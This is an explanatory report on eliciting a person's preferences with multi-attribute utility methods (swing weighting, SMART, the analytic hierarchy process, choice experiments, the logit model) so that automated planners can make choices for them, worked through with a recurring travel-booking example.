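# Eliciting preferences with multi-attribute utility methods for choices delegated to automated planners

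## What does a planner need to know about a person before it can choose for them?

Multi-attribute utility methods turn a person's answers about trade-offs into a formula that scores options. They come from decision analysis, a branch of operations research whose practitioners, from the 1960s on, tried to express the preferences of officials, doctors and managers as mathematical functions. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed the early cases, including a plan for Mexico City's airports, the value of a minute of fire-engine response time in New York, and a hospital nurse's trade-off between running short of blood and letting it expire. In each of these problems, once the plainly inferior options are removed, doing better on one objective means doing worse on another.

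The idea of giving such a formula to a machine is about as old. Yntema and Klem (1965), in *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations*, reasoned that if a person could tell a computer exactly how he would evaluate every alternative, the computer could decide between any two as he would. Keeney reports that their subjects were twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at touchdown. Each pilot then chose the better of two situations forty times, and Yntema and Klem compared his choices with those his formula produced and considered the match satisfactory.

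Here, a planner is software that uses a person's elicited preferences to choose an option or a sequence of actions for them. Elicitation means asking questions or observing choices to learn what someone prefers. Some planners are booking tools that use a scoring rule. Others are AI agents, built on language models, that can search, compare and pay.

### The trip

Delegating a choice involves a set of options, the attributes that describe them, the person's preference relation, and a planner that acts without checking back with the person. An attribute is a measurable feature of an option that matters to the person. The preference relation lists every pair of options in which the person considers the first at least as good as the second.

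Suppose a traveller has to get to a meeting in another city and leaves the booking to a planner, which finds three ways to get there.

| Option | Price | Travel time | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flight | €240 | 4 hours | 450 kg |
| Train | €320 | 13 hours | 50 kg |
| Flight with a stop | €200 | 9 hours | 450 kg |

Each option is best on one attribute, so the planner cannot discard any of them without information about the traveller. The fast flight takes five hours less than the flight with a stop but costs €40 more. The train emits 400 kg less CO2 than either flight, but it costs €80 more than the fast flight and takes nine hours longer.

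The choice of attributes itself matters a good deal. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman, a philosopher of economics, repeats Kenneth Arrow's demand that the description of an option include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman has no general preference between coffee and beer, because his choice depends on the hour, the weather and what he is eating. The table also leaves out things that may matter. If the traveller works well on trains, or slept badly the night before, her ranking of the three rows may change from one trip to the next, and a planner that has only the three numbers cannot account for the change. Including too many attributes also does harm. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost, which includes maintenance, so scoring both would count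 the same money twice. Scoring a baggage fee separately when the fare already includes it would likewise count the fee twice.

### Four conditions on the person

*Completeness* means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the traveller is indifferent between the train and the fast flight, a euro off either fare would make her prefer that option. If she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, the two options are incomparable for her and her preferences are incomplete.

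*Transitivity* means that if a person considers one option at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she considers the first at least as good as the third. Suppose she prefers a fast flight to a flight with a stop because saving five hours is well worth €40 to her, and prefers the flight with a stop to the train because the train costs €120 more and takes four hours longer. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the fast flight to the train. But when she compares those two directly, she might notice the difference in emissions and choose the train. For each option, she would then prefer one of the others, so there would be no best option for the planner to book.

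One can explain such a cycle away by claiming that "the train when the alternative is the fast flight" and "the train when the alternative is the flight with a stop" are different options. Hausman points out that this trick removes any violation of transitivity and so risks making the condition empty. He cites the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A planner also has a practical need for some such rule, because without one an answer about one pair of options would have no bearing on any other pair.

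*Stability* means giving the same answer at different times when nothing relevant has changed. If the traveller has stable preferences and prefers the train to the fast flight on Monday, she will also prefer it on Thursday, given the same fares, timetable and diary. Her preferences are still stable if she switches to the flight because her meeting has moved to the early morning, since that is a relevant change.

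*Procedure invariance* means that logically equivalent questions produce the same ranking. A planner can ask the traveller to choose between the train at €320 and the fast flight at €240, or it can ask what train fare would make the train as good to her as the €240 flight. If she chooses the train in the first question, she must name a fare of at least €320 in the second for the rankings to match. If she names €290, the rankings are opposite, and her booking will depend on which question the planner's designer used.

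Economists count completeness and transitivity among the axioms of preference. They mostly assume stability without saying so. Hausman lists stability with the assumption that preferences do not depend on context or framing, which is closely related to procedure invariance. He thinks experiments cast doubt on both stability and independence from context, and he calls the latter "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

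Of the four conditions, completeness and transitivity describe the preference relation itself, while stability and procedure invariance connect that relation to the person's recorded answers. A traveller's preferences could be complete and transitive every day but rank the options differently each day, in which case a planner could not rely on last week's answers to book her trip.

### What the two theorems give, and what they assume

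In the 1950s the economist Gerard Debreu proved that if a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, there is a continuous function that assigns higher numbers to options she prefers and equal numbers to options she is indifferent between. Continuity rules out certain sudden jumps in the ranking. A traveller who ranks journeys by CO2 alone, and looks at the fare only to break ties, violates continuity because she would pay any sum to save a single gram. No numerical function can represent her preferences over a continuous range of emissions and fares. With finitely many options, as in the trip, continuity holds automatically.

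Hausman explains why the theorem works for a finite set of options by imagining them written on lined paper, with better options higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Every option gets a line because preferences are complete, and only one line because they are transitive. The lines are then numbered from the bottom. Any numbers will do as long as they rise, so 3, 2, 1 represents a ranking of the three trips as well as 100, 2, 1. Economists usually call the result an ordinal utility function, but this report calls it a *value function*, a formula that ranks options whose outcomes are certain.

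Real trips are not certain, since people miss connections. For options with uncertain outcomes the planner needs a *utility function*, a formula whose expected value (the average over possible outcomes, each counted by its probability) does the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which one exists. Abbas sets out a version as five rules:

1. The person can list the possible outcomes of each option and give each a probability.
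2. She can rank those outcomes, ties allowed, without breaking transitivity.
3. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, she can name a probability that makes her indifferent between having it for sure and a gamble on the other two.
4. She accepts that gamble in place of the outcome wherever the outcome turns up.
5. Between two gambles on the same pair of outcomes, she takes the one with the better chance of the better outcome.

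Someone who follows these rules can reduce any option to a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes. The option's expected utility is the chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble, and under the fifth rule, she chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the traveller's best outcome is the fast flight, with a utility of 1, and her worst is a missed connection that strands her overnight, with a utility of 0. She says she values the flight with a stop, if it runs to schedule, exactly as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, so its utility is 0.70. She values the train as much as the same gamble with a 65% chance of the best outcome, so its utility is 0.65. If the fast flight sells out and connections never fail, the planner should book the flight with a stop. But if there is a 10% chance of a missed connection,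 that flight's expected utility drops to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63, and the planner should book the train.

A value function that only ranks outcomes can't settle the choice between the train and a flight with a 90% chance of running on schedule. If the flight on schedule scores 3, the train 2 and a missed connection 1, the flight averages 2.8 and beats the train. If the scores are 2.1, 2 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the flight averages 1.99 and the train wins. The ranking does not show the traveller's attitude to risk, so the planner has to ask about it separately.

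Both theorems show that a utility function can represent preferences that meet certain conditions, but neither shows that any actual person meets them. Debreu's theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's adds independence, roughly the fourth rule above. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, and allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases where a person can neither state a preference between two options nor call them equally desirable. According to Hausman, few economists believe that the axioms of ordinal preference are universally true; some treat them as a good approximation with some noise, and many as only a point of comparison. Neither theorem includes stability or procedure invariance among its conditions. A working formula is not evidence that the conditions hold, because a program can fit precise-looking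 scores even to answers full of gaps and cycles.

Neither theorem justifies reading the gaps between the scores as strength of preference. That reading requires a measurable value function, which Smith and Dyer (2021) discuss in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. In their example, a young doctor scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0 as places to work, meaning that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. The notion is intuitive but contested, since no choice, real or hypothetical, corresponds to a comparison of two improvements. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if anyone asked him to make such a comparison, he would ask what the question meant. Strength of preference matters for delegation when a designer wants the planner to treat a narrow lead in score as a reason for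 caution.

### Where the preferences come from, and what they are for

A planner can learn from a person's *stated preferences*, which she reports in answer to questions, and her *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from her real choices. A choice reflects beliefs and constraints as well as preferences, so a booking can be misleading evidence even though it costs money and an answer does not. Hausman describes people who prefer one option but choose another because they are mistaken about what is on offer. A traveller who booked a flight with a stop last spring may have believed that the train was full, or her employer may have capped the fare at €200. In either case, a planner would be wrong to infer from the booking that she likes cheap flights with a stop.

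A planner's utility formula can describe how a person should decide or how she does decide, and the two differ wherever she errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates expected utility as an account of how people should decide from its use in economics as an account of how they do. Yntema and Klem measured how well the machine mimicked the man, using a statistic they called fractional disagreement. A planner scores best on that measure if it also reproduces the traveller's mistakes, such as her habit of forgetting the two-hour transfer from the cheap airport. Keeney wanted the formula to help people get their preferences straight, which implies that they were not straight before. Viappiani (2014), in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, treats the difficulty as central to building agents that decide and act for humans, because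 such agents need a formal model of the user's preferences and real users are prone to decision biases.

The theory's axioms give a planner only limited help in correcting the user, because they require her preferences to be consistent with each other but don't restrict any single preference. The planner can object that the traveller's three answers form a cycle, but the axioms give it no basis for telling her that avoiding 400 kg of CO2 is worth more than nine hours of her time.

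### Advising and delegating

Decision analysts have worked with doubtful assumptions for decades, and their practice includes checks on them. Keeney called quantifying preferences the weakest link in the procedure. He dealt with this by verifying the assumptions with the decision maker, testing the numbers for internal consistency, and varying them to see whether the recommendation changed. Somebody still had to make the decision. The second Mexico City study had a major impact on what the Ministry of Public Works recommended to the president, but Keeney could not say how much it influenced the final decision. Some of the work he describes was meant to help a company's board members see where they disagreed, rather than to produce a decision.

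An analyst's client sees the recommendation and can reject it before anyone acts on it. Suppose the traveller's answers give too little weight to time, so the formula ranks the thirteen-hour train first. She can tell an analyst that thirteen hours is unacceptable, and the analyst learns that the weight was wrong. If she has delegated the choice to an automated planner, she discovers the problem only after it has bought the ticket.

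The four conditions therefore matter more when the choice is delegated, although the mathematics is the same. If a client says she cannot rank two options, an analyst can leave that comparison open, but a planner with a fitted formula scores both and books the higher one. An analyst who suspects that a question's wording drove the answer can also ask it in another form and discuss the difference with the client. Finally, a client who chooses for herself acts on her preferences at the time, whereas a planner acts on answers that may be months old.

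These conditions matter most when the planner's act is costly, final and unobserved. Keeney thought the standard formulas could be good approximations even where their assumptions fail in places, and weighing several objectives in one's head also leads to errors. A traveller with a refundable ticket keeps part of the client's veto, because she can cancel the booking if she checks it in time.

Yntema and Klem had already suggested a compromise in 1965. They found that two quantities helped to predict whether the machine's decision was correct: the difference between the computed worths of the two alternatives, and the degree of conflict between their dimensions, as when one is much better on time and the other much better on emissions. They proposed using both quantities to define regions where the machine should return the decision to the person. The train and the fast flight, which differ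 by €80, nine hours and 400 kg, seem to be the kind of pair they meant.

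## How is a multi-attribute utility function built from a person's answers?

The standard procedure comes from *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The analyst lists the person's objectives, chooses an attribute and a range for each, and tests whether the person can judge the attributes separately. The analyst then assesses a utility function for each attribute, sets the weights, and checks that the answers are consistent.

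Finding the utility of every outcome directly, by comparing each intermediate outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst, quickly becomes unworkable. In his lecture slides *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, which follow Keeney and Raiffa, Panchal objects that this method ignores any structure in the person's preferences, demands answers that are hard to give, and produces a result that is awkward to compute with. Three attributes with five levels each also make 125 outcomes, so the person would have to answer 123 questions. If she can judge the attributes separately, twelve are enough: nine about the middle levels, three for each attribute, and three about the weights.

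### Objectives, attributes and ranges

Analysts usually arrange objectives in a hierarchy, with a broad aim at the top and measurable ones at the bottom. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes the hierarchy used by Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of American engineering consultancies. The firm's stated purpose was to let employees achieve their personal, professional and financial goals. A planning committee broke this down into twelve attributes, including retained earnings, the yearly rise in base pay and the average level of degree among professional staff.

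Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the group's firms, then looked for a better attribute for each objective. The committee had measured work abroad by how many of the promising foreign locations the group covered. But a major reason for going abroad was to soften the effect of a recession at home, so the committee switched to foreign fees as a percentage of American business, which measured exposure to such a recession more directly.

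People can give a precise answer about a level of an attribute without picturing what it involves. For example, the committee set the ideal average for staff degrees at 2.25, on a scale where a bachelor's counted as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. If a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's, at least half would need a doctorate to reach that average. The target looked too high once this was spelled out.

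Each attribute also needs a worst and a best level, because the weights will refer to the move from worst to best. For the traveller's trip, the worst and best levels are €600 and €200 for price, 15 hours and 3 hours for travel time, and 550 kg and 50 kg of CO2 for emissions. These ranges are somewhat wider than those of the three options, to leave room for other fares and connections.

### Can the person judge the attributes separately?

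A pair of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the others if the person's trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the rest. To test this, the analyst asks for a trade-off, changes some other attribute, and asks again. For example, the analyst might ask a traveller how much more she would pay to cut a journey from 13 hours to 9 if she had a reclining seat, and then how much more if she had a cramped one. If she names different sums, price and time are not preferentially independent of comfort. They may well be preferentially independent of emissions, since the CO2 from a journey has no obvious effect on how much she would pay to save an hour.

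*A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River* (Keeney, 1976) describes a case in British Columbia where preferential independence failed. Ray Hilborn, who was helping to model the river's salmon, answered the questions as he expected the commercial net fishermen to answer them. The attributes at first included the number of boats fishing an area. Hilborn judged that the fishermen would give up more income to avoid crowded water if they fished many days a year than if they fished few, so income and crowding were not preferentially independent of days worked. Keeney dropped crowding from the list because a preliminary analysis suggested that it would have little effect on the evaluation of policies.

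At Woodward-Clyde, the same test led the committee to realise that "ability to attract shareholder investment" repeated what retained earnings and pay already measured, and Keeney reports that the committee removed it. Both problems were fixed by changing the list of attributes while keeping the simple formula.

*Utility independence* is the corresponding condition for gambles. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney introduced the idea in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971).

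The test for utility independence uses a *certainty equivalent*, the sure outcome that a person values as much as a gamble. The analyst asks the traveller what certain travel time would be as good as a 50-50 chance of 4 or 14 hours, then repeats the question after changing another attribute, such as how long before the meeting she departs. If she leaves two days ahead, she might name 9 hours. If she leaves 13 hours ahead, the gamble gives her an even chance of missing the meeting, and she might accept a certain 12.5 hours to avoid it. Her travel time is then not utility independent of her departure time, even though she prefers a shorter journey in both cases. The analyst has to run the test in both directions, because one attribute can be utility independent of another without the reverse being true.

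*Additive independence* is stricter. To test it for price and time, the analyst describes two gambles:

- an even chance of either €200 and 3 hours or €600 and 15 hours;
- an even chance of either €200 and 15 hours or €600 and 3 hours.

Both gambles give the traveller the same chance of each fare and the same chance of each travel time, but they pair fares with times differently. If fare and travel time are additively independent, she is indifferent between the gambles. If she particularly dislikes a journey that is both slow and expensive, she will prefer the gamble that rules it out.

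Hilborn's answers for the fishermen failed this test. Keeney offered him two gambles, each with even odds of earning nothing or $25,000 and even odds of working 0 or 100 days. Hilborn preferred the gamble that paired $25,000 with 100 days of work. The other gamble could have left a fisherman with 100 days of work and no income. Keeney still found it reasonable to assume utility independence, which is a weaker condition than additive independence.

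### The additive and multiplicative forms

If the attributes are additively independent, the utility function is a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, and uᵢ is a function of that attribute alone, equal to 0 at the worst level and 1 at the best. The weight kᵢ, also called a scaling constant, is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. In the additive form, the weights sum to 1.

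Keeney showed in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) that weaker conditions still leave only two possible forms. With three or more attributes, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of the rest, and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the multiplicative form is:

1 + K·u(x) = (1 + K·k₁u₁(x₁)) × (1 + K·k₂u₂(x₂)) × … × (1 + K·kₙuₙ(xₙ))

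This takes as many conditions as there are attributes. Checking them never requires the person to trade off more than two attributes at once, or to consider a gamble on more than one.

The constant K comes from the weights. If every attribute is at its best level, each uᵢ equals 1 and so does u, which leaves:

1 + K = (1 + K·k₁) × (1 + K·k₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙ)

If the weights sum to 1, the additive form applies, and K is in effect 0. K is positive if they sum to less than 1, and lies between −1 and 0 if they sum to more than 1.

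With only two attributes, the same two forms follow if each attribute is utility independent of the other. Take k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3. Then:

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.8K + 0.15K²

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by K gives 1 = 0.8 + 0.15K, so K = 0.2/0.15 = 4/3. Putting this back into the formula gives:

u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

The best level of one attribute alone is worth 0.5, and the best level of the other alone is worth 0.3. Having both is worth 1, which is 0.2 more than the sum. A positive K therefore means that the attributes are what Panchal calls complements, where each is worth more when the other is good. A late departure and a short journey might be complements for a traveller who wants to spend the evening at home before she leaves, since she needs both to do that and still arrive on time.

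K also describes her attitude to gambles. With K = 4/3, an even chance of both attributes at their best or both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An even chance of either the first or the second attribute at its best, with the other at its worst, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, so she prefers the first gamble. A negative K reverses that preference and means that the attributes are substitutes: a good level of one partly makes up for a bad level of the other.

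More general forms require more questions. Keeney notes that Yntema and Klem used one, the multilinear form, for pilots' judgements of landings. It required eight scaling constants for only three attributes. He considered the additive and multiplicative forms the practical choice for about four or more attributes. He suggested fitting different formulas to separate regions where one does not fit the whole range.

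### Assessing each attribute

For a utility function, the analyst can assess each uᵢ with certainty equivalents. The income range for the net fishermen was $0 to $25,000 a year. Hilborn judged that they would always prefer the average of a gamble to the gamble itself, which makes the curve concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. He put their certainty equivalent for a 50-50 chance of $0 or $25,000 at $8,000, well below the average of $12,500. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, so u₁(8,000) = 0.5.

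Keeney drew an exponential curve through the three points he now had. As a check, he asked for the certainty equivalent of a 50-50 chance of $0 or $8,000, and the answer was $3,000. The curve implies about $3,500. He considered the answer "quite consistent", and it probably was for a first attempt, but a $500 gap is sizeable at this scale and gives an idea of how much precision to expect.

When outcomes are certain, the analyst needs only a value function and doesn't have to ask about gambles. A common method is to ask for the *midvalue* of the range, the level that splits it into two improvements of equal worth. If the traveller says that going from 15 hours to 9 is as good as going from 9 to 3, her midvalue is 9 hours, and a straight line fits. If she names 6 hours, an hour saved between 6 and 3 counts three times as much as an hour saved between 15 and 6. The analyst can then ask for the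 midvalue of each half to get more points on the curve.

Smith and Dyer show that the midvalue question can mislead. With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others. That theory defines the midvalue more strictly, as the level at which the person would give up the same amount of some other attribute for the improvement up to that level as for the improvement beyond it. Analysts almost never ask for that, because the person would have to work out two trade-offs at once. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the technique, Roche's study of school budgets, and they doubt that even his subjects kept the other attribute in mind.

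Leaving out the other attribute is safe only if *difference independence* also holds, meaning that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer give an example where it fails. A person values a life as the product of its health quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of yearly consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and the longest life is 50 years. When asked for the midvalue of quality, she would naturally say 0.6, which is halfway. Under the strict definition the answer is about 0.447, because she would give up 40 of her 50 years to go from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same number to go from 0.447 to 1.

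Her preferences satisfy preferential independence, so an additive value function for them exists. But better health is worth more to her in a long life than in a short one, so an analyst who builds the function from the answer 0.6 may rank her options wrongly. To catch this, the analyst should also ask whether the worth of an improvement depends on the other attributes, for example whether cutting the journey from 13 hours to 4 would be as big an improvement on a €600 ticket as on a €200 one.

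### Setting the weights

In the *trade-off method*, the person compares two imaginary options that differ on two attributes, and adjusts one option until both are equally good. Each answer gives an equation. Hilborn judged that the fishermen would be indifferent between earning nothing for no work and earning $7,000 for a hundred days' work. Zero and a hundred days are the best and worst levels of the work attribute, so k₂ = k₁u₁(7,000). Keeney used the number of salmon species in the river as a sign of the river's health. Hilborn judged that raising this number from one to ten was as good as raising income from nothing to $3,000, so k₃ = k₁u₁(3,000).

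The two equations fix the ratios between the weights but not their size, so Keeney added a question about probability. He asked Hilborn what chance of getting the best level of everything, with the worst level of everything otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed outcome with the highest income, a hundred days' work and a single species. Hilborn said 80%, so k₁ = 0.8. With the income curve, the equations then gave k₂ = 0.36 and k₃ = 0.17. The three weights sum to 1.33, so the function is multiplicative, and solving the equation for K gives about −0.73. Because K is negative, income and leisure are substitutes, which agrees with Hilborn's choice between the two gambles on income and working days.

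Keeney also asked Hilborn about one more trade-off than he needed to calculate the three weights. Hilborn judged that cutting the working year from 100 days to 75 was as good as going from one species to ten, which gives a fourth equation, k₃ = k₂u₂(75). With these weights, u₂(75) has to be about 0.47. If the curve for working days gave a very different value, Hilborn would have to change at least one answer.

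For a value function, the analyst can scale the weights to sum to 1 without asking about probability. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes the trade-off method for this case, alongside several quicker methods. With n attributes, n − 1 trade-offs are enough, but the analyst must already know the value function for each attribute to solve the equations.

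*Swing weighting* avoids this problem. The analyst asks the traveller to imagine a trip with the worst level of every attribute (€600, 15 hours and 550 kg of CO2) and to say which attribute she would most want to move to its best level. If she picks price, the swing from €600 to €200 gets 100 points. Suppose she next picks the swing from 15 hours to 3 and gives it 80 points, because she considers it four-fifths as good an improvement, and then gives the swing from 550 kg to 50 kg 60 points. Dividing each score by the total of 240 gives weights of 0.417 for price, 0.333 for time and 0.25 for emissions.

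In SMART, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique, the person ranks the attributes, gives the least important one 10 points, and rates the others upwards from there. Ward Edwards, who devised it, later stressed with F. Hutton Barron that people must judge importance relative to the attribute ranges. They also proposed SMARTER, which uses only the ranking. For three attributes, it gives weights of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. With price first, time second and emissions third, the fast flight scores 0.827, the flight with a stop 0.772 and the train 0.585. SMARTER takes less effort, but it gives every traveller with that ranking the same weights, however strongly she feels about emissions.

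In the *analytic hierarchy process*, developed by Thomas Saaty, the person compares the attributes in pairs, saying which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If price is twice as important as time, and time twice as important as emissions, price should be four times as important as emissions, but people's answers are not always consistent in this way. The analyst arranges the ratios in a matrix and usually computes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which gives a compromise between inconsistent ratios.

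Asking about every pair provides a check on consistency but requires more questions, from 3 for three attributes to 45 for ten. The scale is also too coarse to express the traveller's ratio of price to time, 100 to 80 or 1.25, because it has no values between 1 and 2. The plain form of the question also doesn't mention ranges. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen treat the process as a variant of the same value theory, so its weights should match those from the other methods, but in practice people's weights change with how the question is asked.

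### Scoring the trip

The planner can now score the three options, assuming that the traveller's values are linear in all three attributes and that the additive form applies. The €240 fare, for example, lies nine-tenths of the way from €600 to €200, so its value is 0.9.

| Option | Price (weight 0.417) | Travel time (weight 0.333) | CO2 (weight 0.25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flight | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.731 |
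| Flight with a stop | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.633 |
| Train | 0.700 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.597 |

The planner books the fast flight. The scores come from a value function, so they cannot reflect the risk of a missed connection. Keeney noted the same limitation in Woodward-Clyde's original formula.

The weights also imply prices. The swing in price is worth 100 points over €400, or 0.25 points per euro. The swing in time is worth 80 points over 12 hours, or 6.67 points per hour. Dividing 6.67 by 0.25 gives about €27 an hour. In the same way, 60 points over 500 kg is 0.12 points per kilogram, which comes to €0.48 a kilogram, or €480 a tonne.

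With these prices, the planner could convert each option into a single sum of money and book the one with the lowest total. The fast flight costs €240 for the ticket, €107 for four hours and €216 for 450 kg, or €563 in all. The flight with a stop comes to €656 and the train to €691, the same ranking as before. Smith and Dyer discuss this method, which starts by asking what people would pay for each improvement. It also leads to an additive value function, but it relies on preferential independence and on the assumption that the amounts people would pay do not depend on how much money they have left. That second assumption makes value linear in money. A traveller who would pay €27 to save an hour on a cheap ticket, but only €10 once the fare has used up most of her budget, violates it.

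Converting the weights into money helps the traveller check them. Few people can judge whether emissions deserve a weight of 0.25, but she can say whether she would pay €192 to avoid 400 kg of CO2. If that amount seems too low, the points she assigned were wrong.

Suppose the traveller raises emissions from 60 points to 100. The fast flight now gets 90 points for price, 73.3 for time and 20 for emissions, and the train gets 70, 13.3 and 100. The two options tie at 183.3 out of a possible 280, a score of 0.655. The tie implies a CO2 price of €0.80 a kilogram, because the train costs €80 more, takes nine hours longer (worth €240 at about €27 an hour) and saves 400 kg of CO2. Above 100 points, the planner books the train. If the traveller can say only that emissions deserve between 60 and 120 points, her answers do not determine which ticket to buy.

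The prices also show why a weight means nothing without its range. The first fault Keeney listed in Woodward-Clyde's original scheme was that the committee had set weights without explicitly considering the ranges. Suppose the traveller gives her 100, 80 and 60 points as general statements of how much price, time and the climate matter to her, and the planner's designer then sets the price range at €200 to €320, the actual spread of the three fares. The 100 points now cover only €120, so the implied price of an hour falls from €27 to €8 and that of CO2 from €0.48 to about €0.14 a kilogram. The fast flight now ties with the flight with a stop, even though her answers are the same. If she had done a swing comparison over the narrower range, she would have given the price swing fewer points, and the implied prices would not have changed.

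Further questions can test the formula. With her original weights, the fast flight scores higher than the flight with a stop until the fast flight's fare reaches about €333. If she says she wouldn't take the fast flight at €320, something in the formula is wrong, even though each of her answers seemed reasonable.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one weighting method for the same reason. A trade-off question can check the swing weights: what fare would make a 15-hour journey as good as a 3-hour journey that costs €600 and has the same emissions? Her swing points imply €280. If she says €400 instead, saving 12 hours is worth €200 to her, not €320, so time should get 50 points and an hour is worth about €17. With the new weight, the fast flight still comes first, but the train moves ahead of the flight with a stop, and emissions need only about 72 points, not 100, for the train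 to tie with the fast flight.

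## How do choice surveys and adaptive questions infer the weights?

To set weights directly, a person has to say how much one improvement is worth in terms of another. Few people do this outside an interview, but most have chosen between two tickets. Survey researchers in economics and marketing therefore ask people to accept or refuse a price, or to pick from a few described options. They then estimate the weights from the answers.

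### Asking for a price

In *contingent valuation*, respondents put a price on a change as a whole. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) says the usual question is whether they would vote for the change at a stated cost. Economists developed the method for things that nobody sells, such as clean water in a lake the respondent will never visit. A guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European research project on marine biodiversity, names hypothetical bias as the main disadvantage of such surveys, because people answer about an imaginary market, often for goods they barely know.

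In an early test in 1979, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein asked some hunters what they would accept for their goose-hunting permits and made real cash offers to others. Johnston and colleagues report that the stated selling prices were about 60% too high. Many economists nonetheless read the study as support for such surveys, because the hunters' stated willingness to pay was close to an estimate based on what they spent on travel.

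A planner could ask the traveller for the highest train fare she would pay when the fast flight costs €240. Johnston and colleagues warn against such open questions because respondents may have a reason to answer untruthfully. For example, if she thinks the railway will see her answer, she has a reason to name a low fare. A yes-or-no question at a fixed price is safer, but only if she believes that her answer could affect the outcome and that she would have to pay. A planner has an advantage over a survey here because it will spend her money based on her answers.

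The larger problem for a planner is that a single price for the train doesn't give separate prices for an hour and a kilogram of CO2. If the railway cuts the journey to 11 hours, the planner has to query the user again.

### Rating options and choosing between them

In *conjoint analysis*, which spread through marketing from the late 1960s, respondents rank or rate products described by their attributes, and the analyst works out how much each attribute level adds to a product's value. The name comes from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory of when a ranking of all combinations of levels can be represented by adding or multiplying a number for each level. In *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) argue that real people's rankings generally break at least one of the theory's conditions, and that the theory has no account of error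 to explain these violations. They also object that a conjoint study may ask people to rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls-Royce when they can't afford any of them.

In a *discrete choice experiment*, the respondent picks one option from a small set, then repeats this for more sets with different attribute levels. At least one option must be feasible for her, and often this is the option to buy nothing. Louviere, Street and colleagues note that these surveys typically have four options and eight attributes. Marketing researchers often call the method choice-based conjoint analysis. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, who also use that name, describe it as widely accepted in marketing and policy analysis, though economists still argue about stated preferences for goods without a market.

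| Method | What the traveller has to answer | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | How good is 15 hours to 3, if €600 to €200 is worth 100 points? | A weight from each answer |
| Contingent valuation | Would you take the train at €320? | A bound on the price of one whole option |
| Conjoint rating | How good is a 13-hour train at €320, from 0 to 10? | A score for one combination of levels |
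| Discrete choice experiment | Which of these trips would you book? | The better option in one set |

The last kind of question looks most like the decision the planner will eventually make. It also shows actual fares and times, which avoids the problem of weights set without a range. But each choice reveals little about her weights. She can set three swing weights by giving three numbers, while a choice between two trips rules out only some of the possible weights, and she may choose differently next time.

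### From choices to differences in utility

Discrete choice experiments rest on *random utility theory*, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 and the economist Daniel McFadden later extended to more than two options. The theory splits the utility of option A into two parts:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A)

V(A) is the part the analyst can explain from the attributes, for example by a weighted sum. The random term ε(A) covers everything else that affects the choice. The person picks A over B if U(A) is larger than U(B), so the probability of that choice is:

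P(A) = P[ε(B) − ε(A) < V(A) − V(B)]

To get a formula, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random terms. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which gives no simple formula for three or more options. McFadden instead assumed that the terms are independent and follow the same extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, give the step that makes this useful: the difference between two such terms follows a logistic distribution. With the spread of the random terms fixed at a standard size, the probability becomes:

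P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

This is the *logit model*. Only the difference in utility matters, so adding 10 to the utility of both options doesn't change the probabilities. With more than two options, the probability of choosing A is e^V(A) divided by the sum of e^V over all the options.

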